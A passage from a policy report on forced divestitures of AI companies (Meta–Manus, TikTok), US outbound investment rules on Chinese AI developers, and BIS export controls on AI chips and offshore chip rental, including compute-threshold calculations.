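| Time to separate | About four months from the order | 21 months from the law |
| User data | Manus deleted some users' data from the period after the purchase | The joint venture controls it, in Oracle's cloud |
| Core software | Went back with the company; any copies at Meta are unaccounted for | Licensed from ByteDance and retrained |
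| Remaining ties | Uncertain | License, advertising, online shopping, links to the global app |

Shares are easy to take out of foreign hands because a company keeps a register of who owns them, which a government can inspect. Contracts and user accounts are manageable for the same reason. Manus, for example, announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would delete data that certain users had generated since December 29, 2025, the day of the purchase. Those users had 12 days to back up their data and could restore it after the deletion. The company could single out this data because every record belonged to a known account and had a date.

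The deletion covered only some users' data, not source code or anything Meta had learned. Manus said that "specific jurisdictions" required the deletion but did not name them, so China may not have been one of them.

Nobody can show in the same way that Meta has no copy of Manus's code. There is no public evidence that Meta kept one improperly, but it owned the company for five months before the systems were separated, and an owner's engineers would normally read the code of a product their company had just bought. According to Zhou, much of Manus's value reportedly lies in its algorithms, its system design and its methods for coordinating several AI models. An engineer who understands how those work can build something similar without keeping any files.

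Knowledge could also have passed from Meta to Manus. eWeek, citing Bloomberg, reported that Meta shared tools and data with Manus after the deal. Manus staff worked in Meta's offices and had some access to its internal data systems until June. Many of them presumably now work for the independent company, whose largest shareholder is reportedly Tencent. How much they learned about Meta's own AI work is unknown, but the American government had no obvious way to limit it, because Beijing ordered the separation. Any government that reverses a completed merger takes the same risk, because the staff who leave have already worked inside the other company.

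In the TikTok case, the American government feared what ByteDance might do in the future, by collecting more data or changing what Americans saw. It was not worried about losing technology, since ByteDance had written the algorithm and would still know how it worked after a sale. A sale is a much better remedy for future conduct than for lost technology, because it can take away the owner's access and its power to give orders. It cannot recover any American data that had already reached China.

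The TikTok deal only partly used that advantage. ByteDance lost control of the company that holds the data, and data collection was the concern the Supreme Court had relied on. But the American app still runs on ByteDance's design, and companies in ByteDance's group still sell its advertising. People who mainly feared data collection have reason to be fairly satisfied, but those who feared manipulation have to trust Oracle's review of an enormous amount of code, which is close to the arrangement the government had rejected before Congress acted.

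China's order looks weak as a way to get Manus's technology back from Meta. It was more effective at keeping the team's future work out of an American company, and it was probably most effective as a warning. Founders in China now know that moving to Singapore may not let them sell to an American buyer, and buyers know they could pay $2 billion for a company and have to hand it back.

### What an order for a frontier developer would need to say

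Suppose a foreign company has owned an American frontier developer for a year when the president orders it to sell. The developer has probably given its parent's engineers access to its models, and it may be training new ones in the parent's data centers. An order that dealt only with shares would leave most of the risk in place. It would have to cover at least these points:

1. Access during the sale. The parent should lose access to weights, code and training plans on the day of the order. At Meta and Manus, the reported cutoff came about five weeks after China's decision. Five weeks is ample time to copy a weight file.

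2. Copies. The order needs an inventory of every place where the weights are stored, including backups, earlier versions saved during training, and copies on the parent's servers. It should also cover models that the parent made by modifying the weights or by distillation. A distilled model contains none of the original file, so a list limited to exact copies would miss it.

3. Deletion and its verification. The 2020 TikTok order is a useful starting point. It required ByteDance to certify that it had destroyed American users' data and all copies "wherever located", and it let CFIUS demand audits. It also gave officials access to the companies' facilities in the United States, which would not have helped them search a server in Beijing.

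4. Staff. Some employees will have worked for both companies. The order could bar the parent from hiring the developer's researchers for a period and keep engineers who saw the training methods off competing projects. Enforcing the second rule abroad would be very difficult.

5. Licenses. The parent's right to use the developer's models and methods should end. If the developer relies on the parent's software, it needs a permanent license and a complete copy of the code, so that it never has to go back for updates.

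6. Compute contracts. A developer that still trains in its former parent's data centers has not really separated, because the parent can cut off the machines or try to copy what is on them. But large clusters are hard to replace quickly. The order would need a deadline for moving out, and independent control of access to the machines until then.

7. The buyer. Few companies could afford a leading developer, and many of those that could are its competitors. If the order says nothing about who may buy, it could replace a security problem with an antitrust problem, or with another foreign owner.

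Deletion is the weakest point on the list. An auditor can confirm that the parent erased the copies it declared, search its servers for files that match the original weights, and check network logs for very large transfers. But a dishonest owner could defeat the search by compressing the file, splitting it up or keeping it on a disconnected drive, and it may have controlled the logs during the year in question. An audit makes cheating harder and riskier, but a clean result cannot prove that no copy is left.

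Penalties could help a little. The sale agreement could hold back part of the price for several years and let the government take it if a copy of the weights turned up. This would give a commercial owner a reason to be honest, but a foreign government that wanted the weights for military use would probably accept the loss.

### The case for forcing a sale

The best argument for divestiture is that a sale can end a foreign owner's legal power over a company. The owner can replace managers, ask for technical reports and decide where the company trains its models. A government that controls the owner can do all of this through the owner. After a full sale, the developer can refuse a request from its former parent without breaking any duty to a shareholder.

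A forced sale cuts off the foreign owner's access to future models, which matters more when the field moves quickly. If training methods keep improving as fast as they did up to 2023, a model that the owner copied before the sale will soon be outdated by the developer's next one. The owner could therefore lose more by being cut off from all future models than it gained from the copy. This argument holds for commercial and military competition, but it is weaker if the copied model can help someone build a biological weapon, because that ability does not fade when better models appear.

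A sale also leaves the government with less to monitor than a mitigation agreement does. Under an agreement, officials have to watch an owner that keeps its legal rights and may have strong reasons to test the limits. The government gave up on that approach with TikTok because it doubted that it could detect violations. After a clean sale, fewer contacts are permitted, so a violation is easier to recognize. This advantage is smaller when the former owner keeps a stake and supplies essential software, as ByteDance does, because officials then have to monitor a license as well as the sale.

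A government can also force a sale without proof of wrongdoing. Waiting for proof would make the remedy nearly useless for a frontier developer, because the most likely proof would be that the weights had already gone abroad. Critics can fairly object that this lets a government take a business from an owner that has done nothing wrong, perhaps for political reasons, and China's unexplained order shows how little an owner may learn about the case against it.

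How much a sale achieves depends largely on what the owner has had access to. If a foreign fund has held a large stake but never seen weights or training methods, selling the stake removes nearly all of the risk. If a foreign company has shared offices, servers and engineers with the developer for a year, a sale mainly protects models the developer has not yet built. CFIUS therefore has a strong reason to review takeovers before they close. When it finds one that has already closed, it can impose temporary conditions, and it should use them to separate the companies' systems at once while it decides whether to seek a sale.

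## Which foreign AI developers may Americans fund?

Americans may still invest in many Chinese AI companies. Rules in effect since January 2025 bar them from investing in private Chinese developers that train the largest models or build AI for military or surveillance use, and require them to notify the Treasury Department of investments in some less advanced developers. In October 2026 Treasury proposed replacing these rules with a ban on investing in any Chinese company that develops AI.

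### How the current rules work

President Biden ordered the program in August 2023 under emergency powers and named China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as the only "country of concern". US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) sets out the detailed rules, which took effect on January 2, 2025 and cover semiconductors, quantum technology and AI.

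The US Treasury was concerned about American investors' support as well as their money. It argued that they bring a company prestige, help with management, contacts with investors and recruits, entry to new markets and easier access to further financing. The rule therefore concentrates on investors who are likely to be involved with the company.

Its duties apply to "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone in the United States. An American company must also take all reasonable steps to stop the foreign companies it controls from making banned investments. An American executive at a foreign fund may not direct such an investment, but can comply by staying out of the decision.

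The company receiving the money must be a "covered foreign person". In most cases this means that it works on one of the listed technologies and meets at least one of these tests:

- it has its registration, headquarters or principal place of business in China;
- Chinese citizens, companies or government bodies own at least half of it;
- the Chinese government has the power to direct its management.

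A holding company elsewhere can also count if a stake in such a business accounts for more than half of its revenue, profit or spending.

The rule applies to purchases of shares, joint ventures, new operations in China and some stakes in foreign funds that are likely to invest there. It doesn't cover ordinary loans, but it does cover loans that come with a share of profits or a board seat. Americans may also buy shares traded on any stock exchange and passively invest up to $2 million in a venture fund. Neither exception applies if the investor gets more than the usual protections for a minority shareholder. Money that an investor had firmly pledged before the rule took effect is also exempt, so it can still fund some Chinese deals.

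Treasury, unlike CFIUS, does not review these deals in advance, so investors decide for themselves whether the rule covers a deal. They cannot plead ignorance of facts that a reasonable inquiry would have revealed. If a deal requires only notice, they must file no later than 30 days after it closes, and they may receive only an acknowledgment. Treasury can exempt a deal it considers to be in the national interest. It can also fine violators or make them sell the investment.

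Investors sent Treasury about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, according to US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the proposal to replace the current rule. That is fewer than 60 a year, while CFIUS received 347 filings in 2025. The number is hard to interpret because it combines AI with semiconductors and leaves out deals that investors dropped because of the ban. Treasury has also been looking for deals that investors failed to report, but it has not published how many it found.

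### Which AI work triggers the rules

If a developer counts as Chinese, the rules for a deal depend on what the developer's AI is for or how much compute was used to train it. The table compares the current rule with the 2026 proposal.

| What the Chinese company develops | Since January 2025 | Proposed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI trained with more than 10^25 operations | Banned | Banned |
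| AI trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA | Banned | Banned |
| AI designed only for, or intended for, military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | Banned | Banned |
| AI designed for such uses among others | Notice | Banned |
| AI intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (simulated break-ins) or control of robots | Notice | Banned |
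| AI trained with more than 10^23 operations | Notice | Banned |
| Any other AI | No restriction | Banned |

Under the current rule, a deal that would normally require only notice is banned if the company is on certain government lists. One is the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license to receive specified American exports.

The current rule therefore combines the two kinds of control. Ownership and location determine whether a company is Chinese, and for a general-purpose model the amount of training compute then determines whether an American may invest. This is a problem with startups, because an investor can legally buy into a Chinese company whose models are well below the limit, and the company can then spend the money on a training run that exceeds it.

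### Benchmark and Manus

The American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus in the spring of 2025, about eight months before Meta bought the company. Treasury then asked Benchmark whether the new rules covered the deal, according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025). Benchmark had not filed a notice, because lawyers at several large firms had advised that it did not need to. Other American investors had publicly criticized the deal before the inquiry, so it is unclear whether Treasury would have noticed a less publicized one.

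Benchmark's lawyers argued, first, that Manus did not develop AI models. Its agent ran on models from Anthropic, the Chinese company Alibaba and possibly others, making it a "wrapper", a product built around someone else's model. The rule treats software that runs on an AI model as an AI system, but under a note to the definitions, a company develops such a system only if it does work like designing or substantively modifying the underlying model.

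That note helped Benchmark, though perhaps not enough. Manus fine-tuned some of the models, meaning it trained them further for its own purposes. The rule generally exempts fine-tuning for a company's internal use, but Manus was selling a product. Fine-tuning alone would not have brought Manus under the rule, because it also had to meet one of the tests in the table. The definitions don't specify whether Alibaba's compute would count toward the total for a model that Manus had modified.

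The lawyers also argued that Manus was not a Chinese company. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, was registered in the Cayman Islands. Its staff worked in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China, and it kept its data outside China on servers run by Western companies.

This argument looks weaker. BISI's *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control*, an analysis by a British research institute, places the parent company in Beijing and Wuhan and puts its team in China at 120 people. Under the current rule, a company's principal place of business is where its management directs its activities, so the Cayman registration would not have mattered if the founders were running Manus from China. The rule would also have covered Manus if Chinese owners held half of its shares. Neither point is clear from public information, and Treasury has not announced any result of its inquiry.

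Manus moved to Singapore in July 2025 and cut its team in China to 40, according to BISI. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *When Chinese Tech Leaves China, Beijing Follows* attributes the move to Treasury's scrutiny and calls it an example of "Singapore-washing", in which Chinese startups relocate to become acceptable to foreign investors. The move made later American investment easier to defend, but it could not change the status of Benchmark's investment, because the rule depends on what the company was when the deal closed.

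### The COINS Act and Treasury's proposal

President Trump signed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, on December 18, 2025. The act put the program into statute. Until then it had rested on an emergency order, which a later president could have withdrawn. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) notes that the act also lets the president impose sanctions on covered companies.

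The act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the countries of concern. In *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026), Baker McKenzie expects these additions to have little effect because sanctions already restrict American investment in those countries. The act also adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the covered technologies.

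Treasury published its proposal for carrying out the act on October 22, 2026. For AI, it would make three large changes.

1. A flat ban. Americans could not invest in a covered company that develops any AI system, whatever its purpose and however little compute it used. President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence" in a September executive order, so the proposal refers to "super intelligence systems", as Stan (2026), in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*, explains. Despite the name, the term covers very ordinary products. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* interprets it as including anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones.

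2. A wider test of control. The current rule covers a company that the Chinese government has the power to direct, even without owning half of it. The proposal would extend this to companies under the "control or direction" of any Chinese company, citizen or permanent resident, whether through votes, a contract or some other means.

3. A closer look at location. A company's principal place of business would include the place where it carries out its main activities, even if its formal headquarters were elsewhere.

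Under these changes, Benchmark's lawyers would probably have lost both arguments. Manus makes agent software, and if its founders were still Chinese citizens, they could have brought it within the control test even after the move to Singapore. Rhodium Group thinks the new location test is meant to prevent a repeat of the Manus case.

The proposal would also require American executives at foreign firms to notify Treasury themselves when they knowingly direct a deal that needs notice. An investment that would normally need only notice would become illegal if the target were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (the 1260H list), according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). This ban would matter mostly for chips, since no AI investments would be left in the notice category.

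Stock purchases would remain exempt. Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the rule would apply only to investments of more than $50,000, but accounts differ on whether this threshold would apply to the ban or only to the notification requirement.

Comments on the proposal close on December 7, 2026, and the COINS Act requires a final rule by March 13, 2027. Treasury can still narrow the ban before then.

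A flat ban would be easier to apply than the current tests. Investors would no longer need to estimate how much compute a startup had used, and a young company could not take American money first and cross a threshold later. Rhodium Group attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, which makes it hard to identify advanced models by any single number. The change would also make the AI part of the program almost purely ownership-based, because it would depend only on whether a company is Chinese and develops AI.

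However, the ban would treat a maker of warehouse robots the same as a developer of frontier models. Treasury would also stop receiving notices about AI deals, which have been one of its few direct sources of information on where American money goes. Investors from other countries could take the Americans' place, and Rhodium Group expects this risk to lead Washington to press its trading partners for similar restrictions.

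### Do Chinese developers need American money?

The largest Chinese AI developers probably do not need American money. Alibaba, which trains its own models, announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, roughly 700 times the size of the investment that Benchmark led in Manus. DeepSeek, which came out of a Chinese hedge fund, is thought to have spent well over $500 million on hardware. Access to advanced chips probably limits companies like these more than money does.

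Smaller developers can raise money in China too. Manus had already released its agent when Benchmark invested in 2025, so the first version did not depend on that money. In October 2026, after separating from Meta, Manus raised more than US$500 million (S$639 million), according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund took part. The round was nearly seven times the size of the 2025 investment, and the article does not mention Benchmark.

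But Manus was a much safer investment by then, with annual recurring revenue of hundreds of millions of dollars. An untested startup may find it harder to replace an American backer. Before releasing Manus, its co-founder Ji Yichao published a series of models in an attempt to reproduce o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time. Ji wrote that he was unlikely to finish the work, partly because of his limited "financial resources". Even a modest investment could make a difference to a researcher in that position.

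Founders' behavior also suggests that they value American investment. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada describes "Singapore-washing" as effectively necessary for Chinese startups that want venture capital from countries with strict rules, particularly the United States. Moving a company to Singapore is expensive and disruptive, and few founders would do it if they could get everything they wanted at home. But investment may not be the main reason they move, since a company in Singapore may also find it easier to win American customers and use American models, and Manus depended on both.

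Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military technology "just as surely as technology transfer can". That is plausible for a company short of funds, but less so for one that can get the same amount from Tencent. Semafor's report on Benchmark expressed doubt that $75 million could achieve much in AI research by 2025, but still held that the government should have examined the deal.

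Expertise is harder to assess, because nobody keeps a record of useful advice or introductions. It is also harder to cut off. HSG was the Chinese arm of the Silicon Valley venture firm Sequoia Capital until the two separated after years of criticism in the United States. HSG's investors kept the expertise they had gained before the split, and HSG is now a backer of Manus as an independent company.

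The outbound rules restrict expertise only when it comes with an investment. They let an American advise a Chinese developer for a fee, or work for one and accept shares as pay. This gap is considerable, since Treasury itself argues that benefits like contacts and advice often make an American investment worth more than the cash alone. Closing it would mean restricting whom Americans may work for, which is a much more serious step than restricting what they may buy.

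The exception for listed shares makes more sense, because someone who buys Tencent shares on the Hong Kong exchange usually pays another shareholder, so Tencent gets no new cash or advice. Strong demand for its shares can still help a company by raising the share price, which makes it cheaper to raise money later. American savers can also own a small part of Manus through Tencent, but an American venture fund could not buy the same stake directly if the proposal becomes final and Manus counts as Chinese.

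The outbound rules probably do little to slow the leading Chinese developers. They may matter more for new companies, because a famous backer can help a founder hire and attract other investors. Early investments in them are also small, and Treasury is less likely to hear about them unless the investor files a notice.

### Beijing's own limits

China has also been making American investment harder. Its order against Meta affects even venture funds that never plan to take over a company, because they profit by selling their stakes, often to a larger company.

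Investors can also usually sell by listing the company on a stock exchange, but Chinese regulators are tightening the rules on that too. Many foreign investors use "red chip" structures, in which a company registered outside mainland China owns the Chinese business and sells shares abroad. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) reports that stricter treatment by China's securities regulator is starting to affect how investors plan their exits. A new Chinese regulation on outbound investment also introduces a broad national security review and personal liability, according to Law360's *China's New Outbound Investment Rule Reshapes Deal Risk*.

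These measures suggest Beijing would rather keep AI companies under its control than make them attractive to American investors. They also reduce what a wider American ban could achieve, because some of the deals it would prohibit were already becoming unattractive.

The wider control test could work against American interests. The current rule gives Chinese founders a reason to move their companies abroad, because American investors can then fund them more easily. Sometimes the move is a formality, and the proposal is right to disregard it. But some founders do move their staff, code and data. If American investors still could not fund a company because its founder was a Chinese citizen, the founder would have less reason to leave and more reason to take Chinese money.

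At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that the United States should attract the best people and let them raise money there. Treasury could support that aim by exempting companies that can prove they have moved their operations out of China, perhaps under its existing power to exempt deals in the national interest.

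## How do chip and cloud controls limit what a foreign developer can train?

US export controls limit how many advanced AI chips a Chinese developer can buy and, since November 2026, how many it can rent in other countries. A developer short of chips can still train models, but it has to make them smaller, spend longer training them, or use worse hardware more efficiently. The controls have probably held Chinese developers back, but large numbers of restricted chips seem to have reached China anyway.

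### How a chip becomes controlled

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the operation (how many binary digits the chip uses for each number). Many AI chips work about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by bit length puts fast, rough arithmetic and slower, more precise arithmetic on one scale.

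Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Its TPP is the same for 8-bit operations because it does twice as many of them at half the bit length. If a chip's score differs by bit length, the highest score counts.

The main thresholds date from BIS's *Implementation of additional export controls* (2023). A data center chip needs a license for China if its TPP is at least 4,800. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 can also need one if it packs that performance into a small area, because a buyer could otherwise match a banned chip by wiring several small ones together. Somewhat weaker chips face lighter rules.

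The first controls, issued in October 2022, also set a threshold for how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but had slower connections, and sold it legally to China for about a year. The 2023 rule dropped the connection threshold, which brought the H800 under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP just under 2,400, and the government restricted that chip too in April 2025.

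### How American rules reach chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, so a chip could go straight from Taiwan to China without entering the United States. BIS still covers such chips through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to some foreign-made goods if American technology or software went into making them. Nearly every advanced chip qualifies because American companies make the software used to design chips and many of the machines used to manufacture them.

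This kind of rule can apply to products made by foreign companies. In June 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier, BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and car software that two German subsidiaries had produced. Their plants used equipment made with American technology, and Bosch knew that the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates would receive the goods. BIS said that Bosch's small compliance team had lacked the expertise to deal with the rule.

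A Chinese company can also design its own chip and ask a foreign factory to make it. To prevent this, BIS began presuming in January 2025 that certain advanced chips are controlled data center chips unless the manufacturer or packaging company shows otherwise. BIS (2026) lists three ways to rebut this presumption, which depend on approved or authorized chip designers or on approved packaging companies. The November 2026 rule narrows these options for designers that are located in certain countries or have a parent company there.

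### Who gets a license

Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for some chips. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which is an H100 with better memory, and AMD's MI325X fall within those limits. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed them.

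An exporter that wants case-by-case review has to meet a long list of conditions. The main ones are:

- the chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out;
- the sale will not delay American orders or use up factory capacity that American customers need;
- exports of that chip to China add up to no more than half of what American customers have received, measured in TPP;
- an independent American laboratory checks each shipment before it leaves the country;
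- the buyer does not serve military or intelligence users, and screens anyone who will use the chips remotely.

A buyer that is a cloud company also may not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the license application, unless BIS agrees. In principle, this condition lets BIS track a chip's output as well as the chip, but American officials would need China's cooperation to inspect a data center there, and a weight file leaves no trace on the chip that produced it.

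BIS can still refuse an application under case-by-case review. It expected only about 100 more applications a year, though one application can cover a large shipment.

Oddly, the policy gives case-by-case review to an H200 sent from the United States to a company in China, but applies a presumption of denial if the same chip goes to that company's subsidiary in Malaysia. American officials could probably inspect the Malaysian site more easily. The presumption also covers chips shipped to China from a third country, but that rule has a purpose, because the laboratory tests must take place in the United States.

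### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

For years a Chinese developer could legally avoid the license system by renting chips in another country. BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing power online was not subject to export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

In August 2026, American officials began to map how Chinese AI companies were renting Nvidia chips abroad, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). The resulting rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It requires a license to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that they will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies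 whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5, which includes China. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. That is not quite how it works. The rule regulates what the chip is for, and a license is necessary for exporting the chip, re-exporting it or changing its use within a foreign country. It does not regulate the rental contract itself. The distinction has practical effects:

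1. The duty begins with the seller. An exporter that knows the data center's plans needs a license before it ships anything. Under export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by not asking.

2. The duty can also arise later. If a data center bought its chips for local customers and then takes on a large Chinese one, the owner or operator needs a license for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export.

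3. Chips inside the United States appear to be outside the rule. A Chinese company that rents computing power in Virginia does not cause any chip to leave the country or change its use abroad. BIS would need a different legal basis to prevent that, and whether online access can itself be an export is in dispute.

Data centers that had large Chinese customers before the rule have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legal status of these earlier arrangements are open to challenge. But few cloud companies would want to go to court, because losing access to the next generation of chips would soon leave them with little to rent out.

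BIS will decide applications involving rented chips case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on owning chips. If a Chinese company wants its own H100s in Malaysia, BIS will normally refuse, but if it wants to rent the same chips from a Malaysian company, BIS will consider it.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products in an online shop or videos on a social network. BIS says these do not pose the same threat. A cloud operator may have trouble applying the exemption, since the chips that rank videos for ByteDance could also train a language model, and a customer's workload can be hard to identify from outside.

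### New license requirements in five countries

The same rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter reports the shipment. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data center in Malaysia with these chips without a license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. This exception adds an ownership test to a chip rule, and it will help American cloud companies whether or not BIS intended this.

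BIS says chips sent to the five countries face a higher than normal risk of being diverted elsewhere. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence. The objection is fair, particularly for Brazil, which is far from the Southeast Asian routes that officials usually complain about. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and a lower status under US export rules for countries that tolerate evasion.

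Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule, which is unusual. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS will still have to enforce it. Congress gave the bureau an extra $44 million for enforcement and related work in fiscal year 2026, and BIS has asked for another $215 million for 2027, enough to more than double its enforcement staff.

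### How much training fits under 12,000,000 TPP?

The threshold sounds large, but it is small by the standards of frontier training. For the H100, the calculation goes like this:

1. Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's TPP of about 15,800 gives about 760 chips.
2. Each chip does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so together they do about 7.5 × 10^17.
3. No cluster runs at full speed, because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40 percent of the maximum, a reasonable figure for a large training run, the cluster does 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second.
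4. A training run of 10^25 operations would therefore take about 33 million seconds, or 386 days.

Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 333 of them reach the threshold. Each does 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Together they also do 7.5 × 10^17 a second, so the run again takes 386 days. The type of chip makes no difference, because dividing the threshold by 16 always gives the same number of 16-bit operations. A developer with newer chips needs fewer machines and less electricity, but can't train a larger model without a license.

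The bit length does make a difference. The table assumes that the chips reach their highest TPP at the bit length shown and still run at 40 percent of the maximum.

| Bit length used in training | Useful operations per second at the threshold | Days to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 3 × 10^17 | 386 |
| 8 bits | 6 × 10^17 | 193 |
| 4 bits | 1.2 × 10^18 | 96 |

Training with shorter numbers is less stable, but DeepSeek already used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the training of its V3 model in 2024. Newer chips such as Nvidia's B300 are especially fast at 4 bits, which raises their TPP, so fewer of them (roughly 220) fit under the threshold. A developer that cannot train at 4 bits therefore gets less usable computing power under the threshold from B300s than from B200s.

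DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. A cluster of 760 H800s would have finished in about five months. So a Chinese developer can still rent enough computing power at one foreign data center, without anyone needing a license, to train a model like V3, which was among the best open-weight models at the end of 2024. The largest training runs of 2025 would take far longer. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, which would take a cluster at the threshold more than 50 years with 16-bit arithmetic.

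The limit applies to a single data center or to "linked" data centers, which share resources and balance work between them as one system. A developer could rent below the threshold at each of several unconnected sites. This would be useful for running finished models, since each site can handle its own users' requests, but much less useful for a large training run, in which the chips have to exchange results constantly.

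Under the January policy, much more computing power could legally go to China. If American customers had bought a million H200s, the cap would allow up to 500,000 to go to China, provided BIS approved the licenses. In one cluster, at the same 40 percent utilization, those chips could finish a run of 10^25 operations in about 14 hours. BIS's decisions on H200 licenses could therefore matter far more than the exact level of the rental threshold.

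### How many restricted chips have reached China?

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The research firm SemiAnalysis has since published a much higher total in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which states that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China.

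An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. If many of the chips are newer models, there are fewer chips but more total computing power.

The smuggling cases that prosecutors have made public involve far fewer chips than the estimates of total smuggling. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or a little over 5,000 chips at around $30,000 each. Prosecutions rarely cover more than a small part of a smuggling trade, so this does not refute the larger estimates, but those are inferred from shipping and industry data.

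The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and an important buyer of Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). In November 2026, more than two years after the first investigation began, the Commerce Department cut off Megaspeed and six affiliates by adding them to the Entity List over suspected diversion of chips to China (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Megaspeed*, 2026). No charges or court filings were public by December 1, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

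Some of the chips have reached buyers whom the controls specifically target, including Chinese universities that were already on an American blacklist (Yang, 2026, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*).

Prices suggest that smuggling has not met demand. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a rack of B300s had climbed to $2.8 million by November 2026. Buyers would not pay that if they could easily get the chips another way.

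### How much did Chinese developers rent abroad?

Companies had less reason to hide offshore rental because it was legal, but they did not have to report it either. One indication of the scale is a deal the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025, in which a data center in Jakarta was installing about 2,300 Blackwell chips for INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. At 36,000 TPP each, the chips total about 83 million TPP, which is seven times the new threshold, and the same arrangement would now need a license.

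Developers anticipated the rule. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) relays three unnamed people's account that Chinese companies were trying to reserve foreign capacity in the week before BIS acted. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving capacity, and smaller developers were considering similar steps in Southeast Asia.

Nvidia had already begun to restrict the practice by telling its cloud partners that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from customers outside China. After the rule came out, chip sellers told smaller cloud companies that they would not supply any chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. These contracts rule out even rentals below the legal threshold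 of about 760 H100s. A seller gains little from a small Chinese rental and could face an investigation if the rental grows, so a blanket refusal makes commercial sense.

SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled within about two weeks of the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This is strong evidence that the rule has changed what cloud companies do, but weaker evidence about Chinese training, because some of the delayed deals may go ahead with a license and some customers may find chips elsewhere. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train their models in China and run them overseas. This fits how the threshold works, since a developer can split the work of running a model across many small sites.

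### Are Chinese developers short of computing power?

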